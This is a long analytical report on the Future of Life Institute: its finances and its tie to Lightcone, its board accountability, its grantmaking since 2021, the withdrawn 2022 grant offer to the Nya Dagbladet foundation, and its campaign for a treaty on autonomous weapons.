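FLI publishes more about its finances than the law requires. Its website has its latest Form 990, its conflict-of-interest policy, a summary of its audited spending and a link to its entry in the European Union's register of lobbyists. The German parliament's lobby register also holds FLI's accounts for 2023, 2024 and 2025. Readers can use these documents to trace most of FLI's spending and its dependence on Lightcone.

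FLI also says it refuses donations from big technology companies and from companies trying to build AGI, naming Anthropic and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI as examples, and that it accepts no government funding. The ban on company money addresses an obvious way for the industry to gain influence. As worded, however, it does not mention personal gifts from the companies' owners or employees, and Musk himself paid for FLI's first grants.

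The size of the endowment is much harder to find. FLI's balance sheet showed total assets of $5.7 million at the end of 2025, but FLI's accounts do not include Lightcone's. A reader has to know that Lightcone exists and look up its separate tax return, which usually appears many months after the year it covers.

FLI's tax return adds to the difficulty because it does not report the endowment's size. A charity must state on Form 990 whether it holds endowment funds, either directly or through a related organization. These include quasi-endowments, which are funds that a board chooses to treat as an endowment. A charity that answers yes must report the balances for five years. FLI answered no for 2024, even though its finances page for that year described Buterin's gift as serving in part as an endowment. FLI may have a technical reason, for instance if Lightcone does not classify its money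 this way.

The same return reports a family relationship between the president and treasurer, but its list of officers has two board secretaries and no treasurer. The family relationship entry is probably left over from an earlier year, when Chita-Tegmark was treasurer.

The policy requires minutes that record who disclosed a conflict, who was present and how the board voted, but FLI does not have to publish them. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether directors left the room when the rules required it, or whether the board has ever split over a major campaign.

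### Independence and accountability

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) says its endowment "helps guarantee the independence necessary to pursue our mission without compromise". A charity that needs new gifts every year has to avoid positions that its main donors would reject. FLI once depended in this way on grants from Open Philanthropy, which was wary of provoking counterproductive regulation. Campaigning for strict laws would have been riskier if FLI had still needed those grants. The endowment also makes it easier for FLI to refuse money from AI companies, since it does not have to raise that money elsewhere.

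The same freedom makes the board hard to correct. FLI's directors don't answer to voters, have no members who could leave, and don't depend on donors who could lose trust and stop giving. They choose their own successors, and some of them also control the foundation that funds FLI. Even Buterin can only object in public. When FLI's vetting of a grant proposal from the Nya Dagbladet Foundation in Sweden failed in 2022, Tegmark posted the official statement, and no member or major funder had the power to demand changes on the board.

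The objection matters more for an advocate than for a research funder. A poor research grant mostly wastes money, while a successful campaign for a bad law affects people who never chose to support FLI.

FLI still faces some outside checks. Tax authorities and state charity regulators can act against directors who misuse funds, and auditors examine the accounts each year. Legislators can reject what FLI asks for, and the staff, allies and well-known signatories it depends on can leave if they lose confidence in it. But the legal checks mainly concern the misuse of money, so they would not stop a board that spent honestly on a mistaken policy. Relying on donors instead would not be ideal either, because it would give the richest people the most influence.

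FLI's argument justifies having an endowment, but not leaving the endowment and the charity in the hands of the same few people. A board with a majority of outsiders would be just as independent of AI companies and government funders. FLI could also publish combined accounts with Lightcone without giving any donor a say. The best reason to keep the founders is continuity, because new directors might drift away from the mission or bring ties to the industry. But any self-selecting board faces that risk when its first members retire, as FLI's eventually will.

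The independence may also be temporary. Lightcone's most recently reported assets would cover fewer than four grants as large as the one it made to FLI in 2025, not counting any investment gains. If FLI keeps spending at that rate, it will need large donors again within a few years, and they could set conditions that Buterin did not.

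## Grants since 2021

In July 2021 FLI announced a $25 million grants program, which Buterin's gift paid for. FLI presented it on its podcast as a multi-year program on "AI existential safety", its term for research into how AI could cause an existential catastrophe and how to make one extremely unlikely. FLI has since funded much else, including climate models of nuclear war, journalism, youth campaigning and biodiversity conservation.

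### The Buterin fellowships

The program opened with fellowships for young researchers. Jones (2022) reported in *FLI July 2022 Newsletter* that an outside panel of 25 academics chose eight PhD students and one postdoctoral researcher for the first class from almost 100 applications. Stephen Casper at MIT proposed to work on AI whose inner workings people can interpret, and Alexander Pan at Berkeley on detecting unusual behavior and resisting deliberate attacks.

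PhD fellows receive tuition and fees for five years, $10,000 for research costs and, at universities in the US, UK and Canada, a stipend of $40,000 a year. The Future of Life Institute's *Technical PhD Fellowships* page also sets out what counts as existential safety. Research on stopping AI systems from deceiving their overseers qualifies, but research that only makes AI more capable does not. Preventing collisions between self-driving cars does not qualify by itself either, although FLI considers such work valuable.

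Postdoctoral fellows receive $80,000 a year, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Technical Postdoctoral Fellowships* page. FLI offered the first fellows three years of funding, subject to a satisfactory progress report each year. It later added fellowships for PhD students who study how the United States and China could reduce the risks of competing over AI. FLI's *US-China AI Governance PhD Fellowships* page lists five recipients.

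| Class | Technical PhD | Technical postdoctoral | US-China governance PhD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 8 | 1 | 0 |
| 2023 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 2024 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 2025 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| 2026 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 17 | 4 | 5 |

These numbers are small for a $25 million program. Stipends for all 21 technical fellows would total about $4.4 million if each fellow drew the full US stipend for the full term. Tuition and research costs would be additional.

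Technical fellows must also agree to donate half of their gross pay, including bonuses and stock options, if they take a job within two years at a company that is racing to build AGI or superintelligence and is not pushing for strong binding regulation. FLI names Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI as examples. The condition covers safety teams, and the charity must be acceptable to both the fellow and FLI. Jones did not mention the condition when describing the terms for the first class, so FLI may have added it later.

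FLI has this rule because it wants a research community without financial conflicts of interest. A student who hopes for a well-paid job at an AI company may be reluctant to criticize it. But these companies have the most advanced models and employ many of the people who study their safety, so a student who thinks safety work is most useful there would have good reason to look for other funding. There is also some tension between the rule and Krakovna's job at Google DeepMind.

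FLI will not take applications for any of the fellowships in fall 2026. It says it is pausing to reassess the program and has no date for a decision.

### Later calls for proposals

FLI's next large call for proposals offered at least $3 million for research on the effects of nuclear war. According to FLI's *Nuclear War Research* page, applicants first sent a short letter, and FLI invited the best to write a full proposal for outside experts to review confidentially. FLI expected typical awards of $100,000 to $500,000 and told reviewers to rank proposals by impact per dollar.

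The ten funded projects study the steps by which a nuclear war could cause a famine. Some model how cities burn and how much smoke they produce, others how far the smoke cools the climate and damages the ozone layer, and others what happens to crops. One team had already estimated that a war between the United States and Russia could kill more than 5 billion people, and one between India and Pakistan more than 2 billion. It had used one climate model, one crop model and one fishery model, so it proposed to repeat the work with several. Another project planned to check earlier results against a more detailed climate model. FLI was hardly neutral about the subject, having just given an award to the discoverers of nuclear winter, but it did fund tests of the existing estimates.

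In July 2024 the Future of Life Institute (2024) announced 16 grants of $15,000 each, totaling $240,000. Some recipients studied how AI might affect the United Nations' goals on poverty, health, energy and climate. Others designed institutions to govern AI globally. According to the grants search site Granted AI, FLI wanted practical plans for these institutions rather than theoretical analyses.

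The Future of Life Institute announced a larger call that year in its newsletter *New $4 million grants program!*, offering $4 million for projects to stop AI from concentrating power. One project will build an index of how governments use AI to become more authoritarian, and its researchers plan to include mature democracies. The institute also funded the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, to commission research on safeguards that are hard to remove from models anyone can download. If the research succeeds, it will weaken the case for the bans on open models that Buterin warned about.

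FLI's early 2025 call for proposals was closer to campaigning. According to Granted AI, it offered up to $5 million for outreach to the public and to particular social groups.

### Projects that began inside FLI

FLI staff worked on some projects before those projects received any grant. Anna Yelizarova, who led special projects at FLI, developed what became the Windfall Trust there in 2024 to study policy responses and plan for different futures. It then became a separate nonprofit. FLI's grants through 2024 include none to the Windfall Trust by name, so FLI probably paid the startup costs through its payroll.

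In 2022 FLI gave the Biocomplexity Survival Alliance $1.1 million to launch Wise Ancestors, a platform for conserving biodiversity, and in 2024 it gave Wise Ancestors another $169,000. FLI's stated interests in 2022 included biodiversity and "new pro-social platforms", alongside AI and nuclear war.

### Sorting the grants

In Schedule I of its Form 990, a charity lists the US organizations to which it gave more than $5,000. Grantable's yearly totals make it possible to date the entries that Kindora lists under the wrong years. For 2024, Grantable counts 12 grants worth $6.3 million, and 12 of Kindora's entries add up to $6,285,957. Grantable's percentage changes imply four grants worth about $8.9 million in 2023, which matches another four of Kindora's entries.

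The table sorts the entries by purpose, in millions of dollars.

| Kind of grant | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lightcone and Future of Life Foundation | 0 | 187.61 | 6.51 | 0 |
| Donor-advised fund, final use not stated | 10.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Technical AI research | 0 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.37 |
| Nuclear war research | 0 | 0 | 0.29 | 0.62 |
| Policy research | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.88 |
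| Advocacy | 0.12 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Media and public information | 3.25 | 2.95 | 2.10 | 0.01 |
| Mixed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.97 |
| Biodiversity and education | 0 | 1.11 | 0 | 0.42 |
| Total | 13.37 | 191.84 | 8.94 | 6.29 |

Several entries in the table could be classified differently. The largest is a 2024 payment of $2.5 million to the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which covered the youth advocacy group Encode, the journalism nonprofit Tarbell, The Elders (a group of former world leaders), the Collective Intelligence Project and research on nuclear war. The entry does not show how FLI divided the money. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which received $1.5 million, both promotes research and tries to shape policy. The table lists both payments as mixed.

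Research of all kinds made up 30% of the 2024 total if none of the mixed money paid for research, and 93% if all of it did.

Three smaller cases make little difference. The table counts a 2023 grant to three research institutions as nuclear war research, because FLI used the same intermediary for that purpose in 2024. It counts a $100,000 grant for "finding solutions to collective action problems" as policy research. It also puts the Federation of American Scientists under policy research, although the federation advises policymakers too. Federation of American Scientists' *FAS Receives $1.5 Million Grant on The Artificial Intelligence / Global Risk Nexus* (2024) describes an 18-month project, and half of the money appears in FLI's 2024 return.

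Organizations run by FLI's own directors received much of the rest. Excluding the transfers to Lightcone and the Future of Life Foundation and the $10 million for the donor-advised fund, the entries total $16.3 million over four years. The Improve the News Foundation, where Tegmark is president, received $8.3 million of this, or 51%. Adding the two biodiversity groups, which have Aguirre on their boards, brings the share to 59%. None of the calls described above covered these grants.

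Schedule I also omits most of FLI's support for technical research. The Future of Life Institute's *2023 Annual Report* (2025) lists 16 grants totaling $8,588,000. FLI reported spending $9.9 million on grantmaking in 2023, and the Schedule I entries account for $8.9 million of that. At least $7.5 million of the $8,588,000 must therefore have come from another account, probably a donor-advised fund, or belonged to another year. The report's list also leaves out FLI's largest grant of 2023, the $6.5 million to Lightcone.

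Technical research received $4.6 million, or 54% of the money from the 16 grants. FAR AI, a research nonprofit, received $1.9 million, and the Alignment Research Center received $1.4 million for a team that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. The rest of the money for technical research went to Redwood Research, Ought and Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI.

Policy research received $1.9 million. Grants to the Center for Humane Technology and The Future Society, counted here as advocacy, totaled $865,000. The remaining $1.2 million paid for work that is hard to classify, such as a University of Chicago program to interest students in existential risk.

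### Whether FLI turned away from research

FLI's research funding grew in dollar terms after Buterin's gift. The 2015 and 2018 grant rounds awarded about $8.7 million, an average of $1.2 million a year over the seven years before 2021. The 2023 list includes nearly four times that average for technical research, excluding fellowships.

Research fell as a share of FLI's spending. By FLI's own account, 89% of its spending in 2015 went to AI research grants. In 2023, the 16 grants and FLI's own spending came to about $18 million, excluding the transfer to Lightcone. About a quarter of that went to technical research, or a little over a third if policy research and the nuclear projects are included.

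FLI's funding for technical research has probably fallen in dollars since 2023, too. FLI's audit lists $7.3 million in grants for 2024, $1.0 million more than Schedule I. The only technical research grant on Schedule I was $365,000 for Berkeley's center. Even if all of the extra $1.0 million went to technical research, the total from FLI's own account would be about $1.3 million. A donor-advised fund may have paid for more.

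The projects FLI chose to highlight also changed. Its *2024 Grants* page describes six, including journalism about AI companies and a University of Virginia professor's research on the economics of advanced AI. None of the six is for technical safety research, although FLI says it also joined a funding round for safeguards built into computer hardware.

The eight grants on the Future of Life Institute's *2025 Grants* page include funding for an investigation of big technology companies' relations with governments, films and videos about AI risk, a faith-based project in Utah and a "Pro-Family, Pro-Human AI" project. The grants still support research, through general funding for CARMA, a group that studies how to lower the risks of advanced AI and advocates for its findings. The page also includes a fellowship for people starting careers in European AI policy.

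These pages describe only some of the grants, so they cannot explain why grants by the Future of Life Institute (FLI) rose in 2025 by $19.5 million to $26.7 million, or from 42% to 58% of its spending. On those figures alone, FLI was becoming more of a grantmaker.

Known commitments could account for less than half of the 2025 total. If FLI paid all $4 million of the power concentration grants, the full $5 million for outreach and the second half of the Federation of American Scientists' grant in 2025, these would total $9.8 million, leaving about $17 million unaccounted for. FLI has published the amounts of some grants, such as $350,000 for its *Peace Research and Education Program* (2025). It also funds online creators. But its audited total does not separate research from outreach, or outside recipients from related organizations. In 2023, 71% of the audited grants went to Lightcone.

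The latest tax return in ProPublica's database covers 2024. Research funding may have risen to a record in 2025, but the grants that are already public make it more likely that most of the increase in spending that year went to advocacy. The 2025 return is not yet public.

### What the grants produced

FLI says its fellows have gone on to make "a deep and lasting impact" and to join leading institutions, but it publishes little to support this. The PhD fellowship page lists 15 papers. Eleven come from the laboratory of one fellow, Zhijing Jin, who is now an assistant professor at the University of Toronto. Only five of the 17 fellows appear on the list by name or through their laboratory, and the postdoctoral page lists no results.

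The list is probably incomplete, because PhD students at these universities normally publish, but it does include relevant work. Casper, Xin Cynthia Chen and Usman Anwar, all from the first class, worked together on a 2023 paper about the limits of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training AI models on people's judgments of their answers. Jin's group has studied whether AI agents cooperate when they share resources, and how further training can weaken a model's safeguards.

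It is hard to know how much of this research would have happened without FLI. Students already in a PhD program could apply only if they would not otherwise have had funding for existential safety work, so the fellowship may well have changed what they studied. This condition did not apply to new students, and those with offers from Berkeley or MIT would often have had other funding. FLI does not say how many fellows later joined AI companies, so it is hard to tell whether its pledge had any effect.

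Grantees' announcements are weak evidence, since few organizations criticize a funder they may need again. Open Philanthropy wrote a detailed account of the 2015 round, including its faults. FLI has given away far more since then but has not published a comparable review of its later grants.

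## The Nya Dagbladet grant offer

In 2022 FLI offered $100,000 to a foundation run by the editors of Nya Dagbladet, a far-right Swedish online newspaper. FLI withdrew the offer before paying anything. The Swedish magazine Expo obtained the offer letter through a public records request and reported on it in January 2023. FLI then had to explain why its president had signed the letter.

### The newspaper

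Markus Andersson founded Nya Dagbladet in 2012 and was still its editor-in-chief when FLI made the offer. He had once held a leading position in the National Democrats, a party formed in 2001 by a radical faction that the nationalist Sweden Democrats had expelled. The party dissolved in 2014. Nya Dagbladet shares the party's doctrine of ethnopluralism, which holds that ethnic groups should live apart, each in its own territory.

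Expo calls the paper "pro-nazi", mainly on the evidence of two articles by its editors. On International Holocaust Remembrance Day in 2020, Andersson accused Jews of falsely alleging mass murder. He claimed that the figure of six million dead had religious significance and had circulated without any basis long before the war. Before the Swedish election of September 2022, another editor, Per Nordin, urged readers to vote for the Nordic Resistance Movement, praising its "struggle against Jewish racism". VICE World News found that the same article blamed Jewish interest groups for making Western societies multicultural.

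According to ICCT's *Russia and the Far Right* (2024), the Nordic Resistance Movement claims to be fighting a Jewish plot to subjugate and eventually exterminate the Nordic race. The United States classified it as a terrorist group in 2024 (The Local, 2025), long after FLI's offer.

Nya Dagbladet has also promoted conspiracy theories about covid-19 and the idea that immigration is a planned "population replacement". In September 2022 it ran an article based on a forged report that it attributed to an American think tank. The Russian embassy in Sweden shared the article.

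Expo campaigns against racism, so it is not a neutral observer. Stieg Larsson, later a crime novelist, helped found it in 1995. It also knows the subject well. NOA Project's *Expo*, a profile of the organization, credits it with the most extensive archive of far-right material in Scandinavia. Even without Expo's assessment, the editors' own words are enough to place Nya Dagbladet on the far right.

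### The offer and its withdrawal

The Nya Dagbladet Foundation held its first meeting on 1 August 2022, with Andersson as chair and the paper's senior editors as the other directors. FLI says it told the foundation in August that it intended to make a grant. The foundation asked for a formal letter, and Tegmark signed one, apparently dated 7 September. The letter stated that FLI "has approved a grant" of $100,000 and would transfer the money promptly once the foundation had registered as a nonprofit.

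The foundation probably wanted the letter for the county board in Dalarna, which was handling its registration. An official there doubted that the foundation's starting capital of about $9,500 was enough. Andersson replied in early September that an American foundation had approved $100,000. Expo reported that the board refused to count money that nobody had yet granted and instead told the founders to revise the foundation's stated purpose, although some critics later worried that FLI's letter had helped the foundation to register. The board registered the foundation on 20 October.

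FLI gave its fullest account of what happened next in its *Statement on a controversial rejected grant proposal* (2023). FLI says that further checks turned up facts that "blindsided" it, including the newspaper's endorsement of ethnopluralism, and that it told the foundation in November that there would be no grant.

FLI is the only source for the November date. It did not publish the rejection message with its statement, and Andersson would not discuss the matter with Expo or VICE World News. Some circumstantial evidence supports FLI's account. Registration was the only condition in Tegmark's letter, yet FLI had still not paid when Expo first asked about the grant, eight weeks after the foundation registered. Something had apparently stopped or delayed the payment before any journalist became involved.

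### The first answers

Expo emailed Tegmark in mid-December to ask why FLI had decided to finance the paper. He replied, "We have not approved grants to any person or organization in Scandinavia," and asked where Expo had got its incorrect information. Expo sent him a copy of his own letter, and he stopped answering.

On 18 December Aguirre confirmed that FLI had not paid the foundation and did not plan to, but referred all other questions to Tegmark. Two days before Christmas the law firm Dentons, writing on FLI's behalf, told Expo that FLI and its board had decided against the grant before Expo's inquiry, after detailed checks, and that any suggestion to the contrary would be false. Expo had still received no explanation of the offer letter when it published its report on 13 January 2023.

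Tegmark's reply is hard to reconcile with a letter that used the word "approved". It could be defended in the narrow sense that no approved grant still existed in December, but it did not tell Expo that FLI had made an offer and withdrawn it. FLI's later account also differs from Expo's. FLI says it told Expo on 15 December that it had paid nothing and had no plans to pay, whereas Expo reported that Aguirre gave that answer three days later. Expo may not have quoted all of Tegmark's email, so FLI's version could still be right.

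The Future of Life Institute's statement gives personal reasons for the slow response. Tegmark's mother died on 15 December, the day Expo first wrote. The treasurer was on maternity leave and the secretary was abroad for two weeks. These circumstances explain the delay and perhaps the carelessness of the first reply. They explain less well what followed, because within about a week the institute had found time to brief a law firm, and acknowledging the letter would have taken only a sentence.

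FLI's first public statement did little to help. Tegmark posted it on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for a movement that tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible. Much of the statement criticized Expo. FLI reasonably objected to a headline that mentioned Elon Musk, since there is no evidence that he was involved in the offer. But it also disputed the label "pro-Nazi", noting that Nya Dagbladet had received about $30,000 in Swedish government support in 2021. Commenters replied that Sweden awards press subsidies without regard to a paper's politics, so the money was not evidence of its views.

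FLI said it had rejected the foundation two months earlier because of what the paper stood for, yet it was now citing a state subsidy to defend the paper's reputation. The statement condemned racism in general terms but said that FLI "makes no apologies" for engaging with people across the political spectrum, which left unclear where it would draw the line. On 16 January FLI added that it found Nazi, neo-Nazi and pro-Nazi groups despicable. Its fuller statement of 18 January dropped the argument about the subsidy and expressed deep regret.

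### What FLI knew and what it meant to fund

FLI says that it was "simply not aware" of the paper's extremism when it made the offer, and that in its first screening it had classified the paper as right of center and critical of the establishment. It says it made the mistake because the paper plays down its extremism, and because people now use highly charged labels so casually that many such accusations are open to question.

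The second reason fits poorly with the claim of ignorance, because FLI could only have discounted accusations against the paper if it had seen some. FLI has not said whether it had. Tegmark gave the same explanation to VICE World News and added that FLI's own checks had confirmed that "sometimes these casual labels can be accurate".

The first reason has some support. Forum users who looked at the homepage in January 2023 found vaccine skepticism, pro-Russian stories and ordinary news, but little open racism. Nordin endorsed the Nordic Resistance Movement at about the time of the offer, so an early check might have missed the endorsement. But Andersson's Holocaust article had been public for more than two years.

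A forum commenter who had worked in due diligence pointed out that a basic search would have led to the paper's Swedish Wikipedia entry, which mentioned ethnopluralism and the link to the National Democrats. There was no English entry until January 2023, and editors did not add some of the most damaging material to the Swedish one until a week after the date on Tegmark's letter. But Tegmark grew up in Sweden and could have read the paper itself.

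The available evidence points to a careless check. Nothing that Expo or VICE World News published suggests that FLI's leaders shared the paper's views.

The purpose of the grant is less clear. FLI describes the proposal as a media project directly related to its goals. It had previously paid for videos about superintelligence and nuclear winter, and it noted that Nya Dagbladet was one of the few Swedish newspapers to speak out against stationing nuclear weapons in the country. But Andersson told the county board that the grant was to promote independent journalism in Sweden, which was the foundation's general purpose. General funding would have helped the paper publish everything it printed, while a grant for a series on nuclear risk would have been a misjudgment about a partner. FLI did not publish the proposal, which could have settled the question.

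### Tegmark's brother

The only connection Expo could establish between Tegmark and the paper was Tegmark's brother, Per Shapiro, a journalist who had worked for Swedish public radio and television. Shapiro had written for Nya Dagbladet repeatedly over several years, and the paper presented episodes of his podcast, *Folkets radio*, on its website under the heading "radio reports". Tegmark had been a guest on the podcast and had recommended it on Twitter, while noting that neither brother necessarily shared all the views aired there.

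Tegmark wrote on the forum that the paper had never paid his brother. FLI added that Shapiro had never expected payment, that the proposal requested no money for him, and that his podcast carried no advertising. FLI also said he was shocked by the revelations and planned no further association with the paper. No published evidence contradicts these statements.

These answers address whether Shapiro would have gained financially, but not how the foundation came to apply to an American charity that mostly funded work on AI and nuclear risk, or whether Shapiro vouched for the paper. He told Expo he had no comment on whether he had been involved in contacts between the paper and FLI, and FLI's statement does not address this either. If he had recommended the applicants, that might explain why FLI checked them so lightly, but this is speculation.

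The offer also raises the question of whether Tegmark should have taken part in the decision. He was one of three people on FLI's grants team, and he signed the letter. A forum commenter asked whether he and Chita-Tegmark, then FLI's treasurer, had stepped aside, but FLI did not say in its statement. Under FLI's current conflict policy, adopted after the affair, Tegmark would probably have had to tell the board about his brother's work for the paper.

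### The criticism and FLI's defense

Early reactions on the forum were often harsh. Within hours of Expo's report, the head of communications at the Centre for Effective Altruism, writing in a personal capacity, called the allegation "absolutely horrifying" if true and demanded a full explanation. He later apologized for being too hasty. Other users thought forum members owed FLI an apology for assuming the worst about a charity that had ultimately paid nothing.

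One of the more careful critics argued that at least one of three things must be true: FLI approved a six-figure grant without looking at the applicants' work, it knew their views and approved the grant anyway, or it made a misleading statement about having approved it. In its defense, FLI comes close to accepting the third, but it blames its procedure rather than any intent to mislead.

According to the Future of Life Institute's statement, a grant passes through seven steps. FLI receives a proposal, vets it, decides that it intends to make a grant, tells the applicant, carries out further checks, sends a binding contract and pays. The Nya Dagbladet proposal passed the first four steps in August and failed the fifth in November. On this account, the letter was a non-binding statement of intent. FLI said that "our vetting was insufficient but our due diligence process succeeded".

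The second half of that claim is true. The foundation received no money, and a late check that stops a bad payment is worth having. But the letter listed registration as the only remaining condition and did not mention further checks or a contract, and the foundation used it in dealings with a public authority. Anyone who relied on the letter would have thought that FLI had finished evaluating the applicants. A clause making the grant subject to further review would have prevented that.

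FLI's defense also depends on what the later checks were meant to catch. A forum user who worked at the Centre for Effective Altruism suspected that these checks usually covered formalities, such as whether the grantmaker could legally pay the recipient. FLI did not say how often it rejected applicants this late. If it rarely did, its process had a serious weakness at the stage when someone should have read Nya Dagbladet.

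### Changes and consequences

FLI announced one specific reform. It will request and evaluate more information about an unfamiliar organization, its staff and its history before the organization can advance to later stages. Major universities and other clearly unobjectionable applicants are exempt. FLI also promised more internal review and, where appropriate, outside review.

The new check comes before any promise of money, so it addresses the error that FLI admitted. In the statement, FLI did not commit to changing the wording of its letters, announce a rule for applicants with ties to a director's family, or say who would judge whether an applicant needed outside review.

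The affair did FLI little visible financial harm. Its endowment was already in Lightcone, so angry donors had little leverage. Other donations rose from about $20,000 in 2022 to about $625,000 in 2023. Tegmark remained president, and no director left the board.

Tegmark's public standing also recovered quickly, at least outside the effective altruism movement. In March 2023, ten weeks after Expo's report, FLI published an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. By August the letter had 33,002 signatories, according to *Why the Swedes are losing the AI debate* (Olsson, 2023). That month Tegmark appeared on *Sommar*, a Swedish public radio program, and warned that AI would probably wipe out humanity. *What Max Tegmark really said about AI risk* (Haggstrom, 2024) discusses a later dispute over the broadcast, which was about his views on AI.

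Any loss of trust among researchers and other funders is harder to detect. One forum user who checked again after a month found no new information and was still worried about how FLI had come so close to making the grant.

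## The campaign against autonomous weapons

FLI's oldest campaign is for an international treaty on autonomous weapons. It started with an open letter in 2015, and FLI later added a pledge, a series of films and direct work with diplomats. The letters and films are meant to press governments to act. If enough governments agree to negotiate, they can write rules that bind every state that ratifies them. In October 2026, 163 states voted for such negotiations. The United States and Russia voted against, and a month later a conference in Geneva failed to open negotiations.

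### The letter and the pledge

Toby Walsh, an AI researcher, released the 2015 letter at one of the field's main conferences. The signers warned that autonomous weapons would be feasible within years rather than decades, and compared their importance to that of gunpowder and nuclear arms. By August 2017 the signers included over 3,100 researchers in AI or robotics, according to the Future of Life Institute (2017). Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk were among the best-known signers. The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Systems* page now shows 34,378 signatures.

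The letter's signatories asked governments to act but made no promises themselves. The same was true of a 2017 letter in which heads of robotics and AI companies urged the UN's weapons negotiators to "find a way to protect us all from these dangers".

Signers of the 2018 pledge promised neither to take part in nor to support the development, manufacture, trade or use of lethal autonomous weapons. They also called on governments to create "strong international norms, regulations and laws" against these weapons (Future of Life Institute, 2018). The pledge now has 5,218 signatures, most of them from its first year.

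FLI cannot enforce the pledge, and few people who work for arms makers are likely to have signed it. But researchers can have some influence by refusing to cooperate. *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Davey, 2018) describes a boycott that Walsh led that spring against KAIST, a South Korean university that planned to open an AI weapons laboratory with an arms company. More than 50 leading researchers from 30 countries joined. Within a week KAIST promised not to do research on autonomous weapons that lacked meaningful human control. The same tactic may not work against armies, which don't depend on the goodwill of foreign academics as universities do.

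In February 2026 Anthropic refused an ultimatum from the US Department of War. In FLI's *Statement from Max Tegmark on the Department of War’s ultimatum* (2026), Tegmark praised Anthropic and OpenAI for supporting the principle that AI should never kill people without meaningful human control. He also said that people's safety should not depend on a company's internal policy, and asked lawmakers to put such limits into law.

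### The Slaughterbots films

Stuart Russell, an AI professor at Berkeley who had concluded that the researchers' warnings were not getting across, came up with the idea for the first film. He told Crowder (2017) that he wrote a one-page outline and met some people who could produce the film. Little of his outline survived in their script. FLI then paid for the production by Space Digital, a British company. FLI and Russell released *Slaughterbots* on 12 November 2017.

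The film lasts about eight minutes. A technology executive presents a palm-sized drone that recognizes faces and kills with a small explosive charge. He claims that $25 million buys enough of them to kill half a city, and that nuclear weapons are now obsolete. Unknown attackers later use the drones to murder members of Congress and student activists. At the end, Russell appears as himself and says the film shows what would happen if people combined and miniaturized technologies that already exist. He warns that little time is left to act.

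Russell's main argument was that an autonomous weapon becomes a weapon of mass destruction "because you can launch as many as you want". An army that needs a human operator for every drone can attack only as many targets at once as it has operators. If the drones choose their own targets, only money and manufacturing limit how many the army can attack.

Common Dreams (2017) reported that Russell and FLI showed the film in Geneva at an event hosted by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, while a UN group of government experts was holding its first meeting on autonomous weapons. The film soon passed two million views on YouTube. FLI put the total at about 60 million views by April 2018 and more than 70 million by 2021. Those figures presumably include copies on other sites, and FLI does not explain how it counted them.

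In December 2017 Paul Scharre, a defense analyst at the Center for a New American Security, replied to the film with *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*. He argued that every military technology has a countermeasure, that the US government was already working on ways to jam, net and shoot down small drones, and that chicken wire would stop the ones in the film. He also doubted that a treaty would help, because terrorists could still build crude robotic weapons at home. He added that a ban might not even cover the drones in the film, because they are fairly good at hitting only their intended victims.

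Russell, Aguirre, Tegmark and Ariel Conn replied to Scharre in the same magazine a month later. They argued that autonomous weapons could plausibly become weapons of mass destruction. They wrote that his doubts about bans were inconsistent with the historical record, and that it was wishful thinking to expect an unregulated arms race to make people safer.

Neither side could establish how well defenses would work against a mass attack. *The Economist* judged at the time that drones could not yet coordinate as they do in the film, but that the idea might seem much less fictional by 2022. A Swiss government center tested a three-gram explosive charge on a model head and concluded that a victim would be very unlikely to survive, which made a single such drone fairly realistic. The claim that a swarm could kill half a city was much more speculative because it assumed that nobody had prepared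 a defense, though it is easier to protect a building with wire than to protect people in the street.

Scharre was right that a treaty would not stop a terrorist from building weapons in a workshop. The attack in the film, however, requires mass production, which a treaty could restrict. His point about accurate weapons was a good objection to a ban that covered only indiscriminate ones. FLI's current proposal avoids that objection by also banning weapons that target people, however accurate they are.

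FLI released a sequel, *Slaughterbots – if human: kill()*, on 30 November 2021, two weeks before a major UN conference on conventional weapons. Space Film & VFX produced it (Future of Life Institute, *Slaughterbots Sequel Warns of Widespread Proliferation of Lethal AI Unless UN Acts*, 2021). The film shows attacks on civilians in a future where armies are no longer the only users of autonomous weapons (Jones, *Special Newsletter*, 2021). It ends by calling for the UN to ban autonomous weapons that target people. It passed two million views on YouTube in just over a week.

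The Future of Life Institute (FLI) released another video, *Slaughterbots and the urgent fight to stop them*, on 26 March 2025. By then FLI was presenting the danger as a current one, and its page on the subject is headed "Slaughterbots are here".

### The treaty FLI wants

FLI wants states to ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. The ban would cover weapons that target people, behave very unpredictably, or operate beyond meaningful human control. Rules for other autonomous weapons would limit where and for how long they operate. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes respect for the laws of war, supports the same approach.

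These terms would probably let a navy keep a system that automatically shoots down missiles near its ships, but they would bar an army from using a drone that targets soldiers by their uniforms, even if the drone never made a mistake. Aguirre told Computer Weekly that a treaty would not stop countries from developing defenses against autonomous weapons.

The hardest term to define is "meaningful human control". A person who studies one target for ten minutes clearly has more control than one who approves a list of fifty in the same time, but states have not agreed how much control is enough. In its guide for diplomats, the Future of Life Institute (2024) responds that states do not need a definition to start negotiating, and that talks on the treaty banning cluster munitions opened without one. This is a fair answer to anyone who wants to delay the talks, but negotiators would still have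 to define the term eventually, and a loose definition could leave the ban with little effect.

### The case that existing law is enough

The United States and Russia, among others, say a new treaty is unnecessary because existing law covers these weapons. Human Rights Watch (2021), a campaigning organization that favors a treaty, reported that most states at the Geneva talks in autumn 2021 wanted one and a minority considered existing law adequate.

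Military lawyers who share the minority view against a ban argue that international humanitarian law applies to every weapon. It requires attackers to distinguish soldiers from civilians, avoid civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military gain, and take precautions. Commanders and states keep these duties when they use a machine, so a commander who releases a weapon that cannot tell soldiers from civilians is already breaking the law. These lawyers also argue that a ban would prevent the use of weapons that might save civilian lives by making this distinction, perhaps better than an exhausted soldier.

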